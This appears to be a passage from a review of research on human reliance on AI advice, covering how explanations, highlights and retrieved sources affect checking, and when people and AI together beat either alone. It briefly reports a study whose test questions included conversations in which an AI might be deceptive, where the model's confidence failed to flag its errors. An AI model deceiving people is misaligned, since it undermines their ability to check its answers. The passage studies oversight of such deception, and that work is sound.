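In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort involved, though not always consciously, when they decide whether to accept an AI's answer, check it, or do the task alone. They expect an explanation to reduce overreliance only if it makes checking more attractive than the other two options.

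A simplified calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that checking always reveals an error and that doing the task always produces the right answer. Let p be the AI's accuracy, b the value of a correct answer, k the cost of checking and m the cost of doing the task. Accepting without checking is worth p·b on average. Checking, and redoing the task if the AI is wrong, is worth b − k − (1 − p)·m. Doing the task alone is worth b − m. Checking is therefore the best choice only if

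k < p·m and k < (1 − p)·(b − m).

The first condition requires checking to take less effort than doing the task, by some margin. Beer reviews fail it because a reader can't rule out a complaint elsewhere in the review without reading the rest, so checking (k) takes about as much effort as doing the task (m). The second condition depends on the stakes and on how often the AI errs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents and doing the task takes effort valued at ten cents. Checking an AI that is right 80% of the time is then worthwhile if it takes effort valued at less than eight cents. People have less reason to check a more accurate AI, so the limit falls to two cents if the AI is right 95% of the time.

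#### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Its explanation was a coloured path from the start to that exit, and the path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the coloured path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a large maze.

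The same path written out as directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help. Readers had to trace the directions through the maze themselves, so checking again took a lot of effort. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made errors more obvious, people accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people tested this version. People also relied on wrong answers less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

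These results support the view that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easier to check, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw that proved the path impossible. Word highlights on a misclassified review rarely contain such clear proof of an error.

#### Explanations as proof

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even though the problem is hard to solve. For a single decision, they consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer.

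Fok and Weld, like González and colleagues, argue that a highlighted phrase can settle a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, but not the sentiment of a review. Highlights can still reveal that an AI relied on something absurd, as when a classifier labelled a film "Crime" because of an insurance agent. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible. And when its reason looks wrong, its answer may still be right, so the person has to solve the problem anyway.

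They support their claim with a table of 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these didn't let people verify the AI's answer. People working with AI did better than either people or AI alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. They did better than either alone in all five results where the explanations allowed verification.

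There is reason to be cautious about a match this close. Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, so the table can't test the theory as a new experiment would. They also count the quiz-bowl work of Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, although neither of the quiz-bowl experiments described earlier measured both the players and the AI alone on the same questions.

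A passage can confirm an AI's answer, but a passage that fails to support the answer doesn't prove it false. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) quotes a participant who was checking whether a statement agreed with a non-disclosure agreement. The participant rejected the AI's answer because none of the highlighted sentences discussed the statement. This is sensible if the highlights cover every relevant clause, but if the model missed one, the participant could reject a correct answer.

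### Checking answers from language models

Language models can produce explanations that are quick to read but hard to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with source text. Its 162 participants checked answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

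One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as the best matches for the answer. The last group saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. The acceptance rates below for right and wrong answers were calculated from the published averages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (r) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | Accuracy | d′ | Seconds per answer |
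|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 2.0 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 1.9 | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 1.8 | 25 |

People shown explanations were the fastest, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers and were no less confident in their judgments than the other groups. People shown paragraphs saved time and accepted few wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information people needed.

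The differences in overall accuracy were not significant (p = .08), and d′ was similar in all three groups. The aids mainly changed how readily people accepted an answer. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, those given explanations would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for those given the full article and 84% for those given the paragraphs. The explanation group would still miss 60% of the AI's errors, so an organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the aid that was worst at catching mistakes.

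The experiment also put explanations at a disadvantage. According to the instructions, a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model that produced the answers to justify them, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. A model that actually looked for errors might have helped people more.

The results also depended on the type of answer. Accuracy was similar in all groups for short facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. A list of threats to an animal may draw on several parts of an article, so readers can't tell from a few paragraphs whether it is complete. Checking a summary is like judging a whole review in this respect.

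In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, people who saw retrieved passages did better than those who saw ChatGPT's explanation when that explanation was wrong. Showing people both the passages and the explanation did not improve on showing just one of them.

Other recent work is more encouraging about sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large 2025 experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring explanations by how well they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so an explanation that persuades people without helping them do this would score poorly.

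Passages can help only if people read them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that in some earlier studies of AI-assisted search, few people inspected the sources behind an answer. In its experiment, participants could open two passages by clicking buttons next to each fact-checking verdict. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase overreliance in this study, and participants often used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. However, checking was their whole task and the passages were one click away, so people who only want a quick answer may not open them.

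## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

Even if an aid helps people reject an AI's wrong answers, the pair may still be less accurate than the AI alone. The pair can be more accurate than either alone only if the person and the AI make different mistakes and the person has some way to tell which answer to take when they disagree.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a person and an AI each label 100 reviews as positive or negative, and each gets 84 right. If they make the same 16 mistakes, they agree on every review, so comparing answers can't expose an error and the best they can do together is 84%. If they make their mistakes on different reviews, they disagree on 32, and one of them is right each time, so a person who always knew which answer to trust would reach 100%. Most real pairs fall between these extremes, as they would if their errors were independent.

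| Errors | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Ceiling | Accuracy if the person settles 70% of disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 84 | 0 | 16 | 84% | 84% |
| Independent | 70.6 | 26.9 | 2.6 | 97.4% | 89% |
| All different | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The ceiling on the pair's accuracy is the share of reviews that at least one partner gets right. Reaching it requires always choosing the right partner when they disagree. A person who settles each disagreement with a coin toss averages 84% in all three cases, however different the errors are.

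The example assumes that people keep every answer they share with the AI. With more than two possible answers, a pair can sometimes do better than this ceiling, because discussion may lead them to an answer neither had at first. This happened in 5.5% of cases in the quiz-bowl tournaments.

### Why the AI added less on book reviews

Bansal and colleagues wanted an AI about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In their pilots, unaided people were right on 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews, close to the AI's 84%. But in the main experiment, AI help raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points on beer reviews and only about two on book reviews.

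The researchers link this to how much the AI's errors overlapped with people's. People often struggled with beer reviews that the AI classified correctly, so its advice could help them. This happened less often with book reviews, where the AI's errors were more closely correlated with people's.

In Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis, the AI could correct more of people's mistakes on beer reviews than on book reviews. The AI was right and an unaided person wrong on about eight of the beer reviews, but on fewer than five of the 50 book reviews. The person was right and the AI wrong on six or seven reviews in each set. If the two had always gone with whichever was right, their accuracy would have been about the same on both sets, 98% for beer and 97% for books.

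People seem to have used the AI's advice about as well on books as in the other experiment. Assuming they kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they settled roughly 70% of the disagreements correctly in both experiments. But on books they had fewer disagreements to settle and started from a higher accuracy.

### Earlier studies in which the AI was far ahead

In the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues collected, explanations raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone did better still. Three of the results were:

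| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |

The hotel-review study used word highlights, and its participants were barely better than a coin toss. Someone who guesses will be right on about half of the AI's mistakes, so if the pair always chose the correct answer when they disagreed, their accuracy would be well above the AI's own. But someone who is guessing can't tell when to overrule the AI, so the pair can't get anywhere near that accuracy.

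Bansal and colleagues also point out that when an AI is much more accurate than people, people may get wrong every case that the AI gets wrong. Choosing between the two answers then can't make the pair more accurate than the AI alone, and no explanation can help with a case that both got wrong. They name one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but that study didn't compare explanations with a simple alternative such as showing the book's title or the system's rating.

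### Averages across hundreds of comparisons

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples.

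| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were the better partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the stronger partner alone did better than the two together. The loss was slightly larger for tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27), which include text classification. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The analysis treated explanations as one category, so it doesn't rule out that some kinds help and others harm, and it provides little evidence about word highlights in particular.

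Two of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues review used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

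There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. A bird expert who is more accurate than the AI can ignore it and still do as well as the better of the two, so every correction they accept is a gain. Someone judging hotel reviews, where the AI is more accurate, would have to defer to it almost entirely to do as well, and most people are reluctant to do that.

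#### Feedback and newer systems

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the meta-analysis and found that participants got feedback on whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers. When participants got explanations without feedback, the human–AI pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was +0.3, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

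That could mean explanations help once people have learned when the AI goes wrong, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. People got feedback after every answer on the beer and book reviews, and there a person and the AI together did better than either alone, with or without highlights.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version has 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern was much the same, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

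In this version, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. For gains over whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, the researchers single out division of labour, where the two each handle different parts of a task. They warn that these comparisons between studies don't establish causes, and that the agents may have made mistakes that the researchers' small manual checks missed.

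### Counting the same evidence twice

People and AI systems make some of the same errors, partly because they use the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) models what happens when people don't account for this overlap.

In the model, each partner sees some of the available cues, such as the compliment about a beer's smell or the complaint about its taste. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the person fully trusts the AI but treats its answer as independent evidence. A cue that both have seen then counts twice. The accuracy of the final decision is

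Φ( (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2·(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)) ),

where τ_H and τ_A measure how much evidence the person and the AI have, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Either partner alone has an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)). The term with λ is the penalty for double counting.

For a person who is right 84% of the time alone, the formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Accuracy together if the AI is also right 84% of the time | AI accuracy at which the pair beats both partners |
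|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | up to 99% |
| 50% | 87% | up to 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 81% to 85% |

When the AI's information overlaps 90% with the person's, an AI that is right 76% of the time lowers the person's accuracy from 84% to about 83%. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the more accurate of the two working alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise finds that an informative AI signal can make decisions worse when people ignore how much it overlaps with what they already know.

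One-sided highlights might encourage this kind of double counting. A reader who has already noticed "gorgeous" in the beer review learns nothing new about the beer when the word turns green, but may still become more confident that the review is positive. The model doesn't cover highlights, and nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a chatbot's unhighlighted response. AI help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. People paired with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, people reached 79.5% and the model alone 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

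The main problem in these data was that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double counting was a smaller problem because the estimated overlap was low. In a simulation, a rule that followed GPT-4o on 92% of disagreements instead of 70% raised accuracy to 87.7%, which was still slightly below GPT-4o's own score.

### Letting confidence decide who answers

If people are poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, a system can choose for them. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on oversight, did this for fact-checking. The AI checked 1,918 sentences and got 87.7% right, while individual people got 75.1%. The system kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62% and otherwise took the majority verdict of several people. This raised accuracy to 89.3%.

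The combination worked because people's majority verdict was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI's on the low-confidence sentences. The gain on the whole set was small because people decided only 15% of the cases.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the sentences they passed to people, none of which used word highlights. The best was a list of search results with quotations from the sources and no verdict or reasoning from the AI. It raised people's accuracy by eight points where the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm where the verdict was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

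Some of that last gain may have come from practice. The researchers collected the 91.3% result in a later round, open to people who had already taken part, and compared it with the first round. By a third round, unaided people had improved to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were without help.

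Routing questions to either the AI or people based on confidence has worked less well elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, tested GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources, including long texts, expert science problems and conversations in which an AI might be deceptive. On the eight sources used to test routing, the AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

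The weak point was the AI's confidence, which was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the deception questions. People were sometimes good at spotting what the AI missed on those questions, though.

When the researchers showed people GPT-5-mini's two best answers to the questions it was least confident about, without highlights, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was significant only on questions the AI got right. People tended to anchor on the first answer, even when the second was correct.

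### Checking court files with highlighted quotations

The most encouraging recent result comes from a task in which finding the evidence takes most of the time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (July 2026) tested an AI assistant for courts in debt cases. A court issues a default judgment in favor of the side that sued when the other side never responds. Court staff must first check that the paperwork, about 55 pages per case, meets a list of legal requirements.

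The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, classified each requirement as met or unmet and gave a short explanation with quotations. It also highlighted the quoted lines in the original documents. The highlights let readers check the evidence, but they don't show which words led to the model's answer.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The table shows the four requirements with the most defects.

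| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |

On six of the seven requirements, students working with the assistant scored higher than students alone or the assistant alone. They beat the assistant by only one to three points, and the researchers did not show that these differences were statistically significant. The evidence that they outperformed unaided students is much stronger.

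Students who had the assistant's help caught most of its mistakes. On some requirements, though, students without it judged more of the cases it got wrong correctly, so the assistant caused some overreliance. Worledge and colleagues found that students gained more from its right answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When unaided students rejected a case over the date of last payment, they were right 41% of the time, compared with 57% for assisted students. Both groups found nearly all of the 32 real defects of this kind. Other defects were rarer, and only six cases had a faulty record of who had owned the debt. Each group found three of those six, so the study provides little evidence on whether the assistant helps people catch them.

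The experiment didn't test the quotations without highlighting, so the contribution of the colours is unknown. Worledge and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which AI highlighting of legal complaints saved 206 law students 30% of their time without a measurable loss of quality.

### Less room for correction as AI improves

As an AI becomes more accurate, people have fewer of its mistakes to correct but just as many chances to overrule it wrongly. The table is based on a hypothetical person who is right 84% of the time when working alone and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

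| AI accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Disagreements the person must settle correctly to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 63% |
| 95% | 4.2% | 15.2% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 15.8% | 95% |

On the beer and book reviews, people helped by the AI settled about 70% of their disagreements with it correctly. At that rate, they would be less accurate than an AI that was right 95% of the time, even though they could in principle raise its accuracy to 99%.

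It is probably too generous to assume that people's errors are independent of the AI's when the AI is very accurate. The AI will have solved the easy cases, and people may struggle with the rest. In the May 2026 study, people also had difficulty with many of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong. The researchers left one set of factual questions out of their routing tests because the model had answered 98.3% of them correctly.

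A small gain can still be worthwhile if the errors are harmful. At 99% accuracy, an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and the person in the table would get 84 of those cases right alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may make sense where they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if average accuracy doesn't improve. But a person who reads all 10,000 cases will also disagree with the AI on about 1,580 that the AI got right, so an aid would have to help them tell the 84 from the 1,580.

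### Highlighting what the person lacks

Ordinary highlights show what mattered to the AI, whether or not the reader already knows it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, instead highlight information that people aren't already using. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, starts from the value that an AI's prediction V adds to a person's own decision D:

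added value = R(D and V) − R(D).

R is the best average score an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. If people already use everything in the AI's prediction, the added value is zero, however accurate the AI is.

To estimate how much the AI adds to human judgment, the researchers collect decisions from people working without the AI. They train one model to predict the truth from those decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the AI's predictions together. The added value is how much better the second model supports a decision than the first. For a single case, the method uses Shapley values to divide this added value among the case's features, much as SHAP divides up the prediction itself. The interface highlights features whose share exceeds a threshold.

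Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers labelled two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, and another used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs were about equally accurate.

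The AI that used all six facts reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation, by 5.9 with ordinary SHAP values, and by 6.9 when the interface also highlighted the complementary features. With the other AI, which had little to add, the reduction with highlights was 5.3 points. So the highlights seem to help only when the AI has information the person lacks.

The researchers built that advantage into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They measured improvement over people alone, so the result doesn't show that the pair beat the AI. The highlights also marked rows in a table of facts about a house, rather than words in a text. With a review, the person and the AI read the same words, so the AI can add only what the person overlooks or misunderstands. To learn which words readers miss or misread, a version for text would need judgments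 that people made without help on many similar reviews. In the beer review, it might highlight "sour" but not "gorgeous" if readers tended to stop before reaching "sour".
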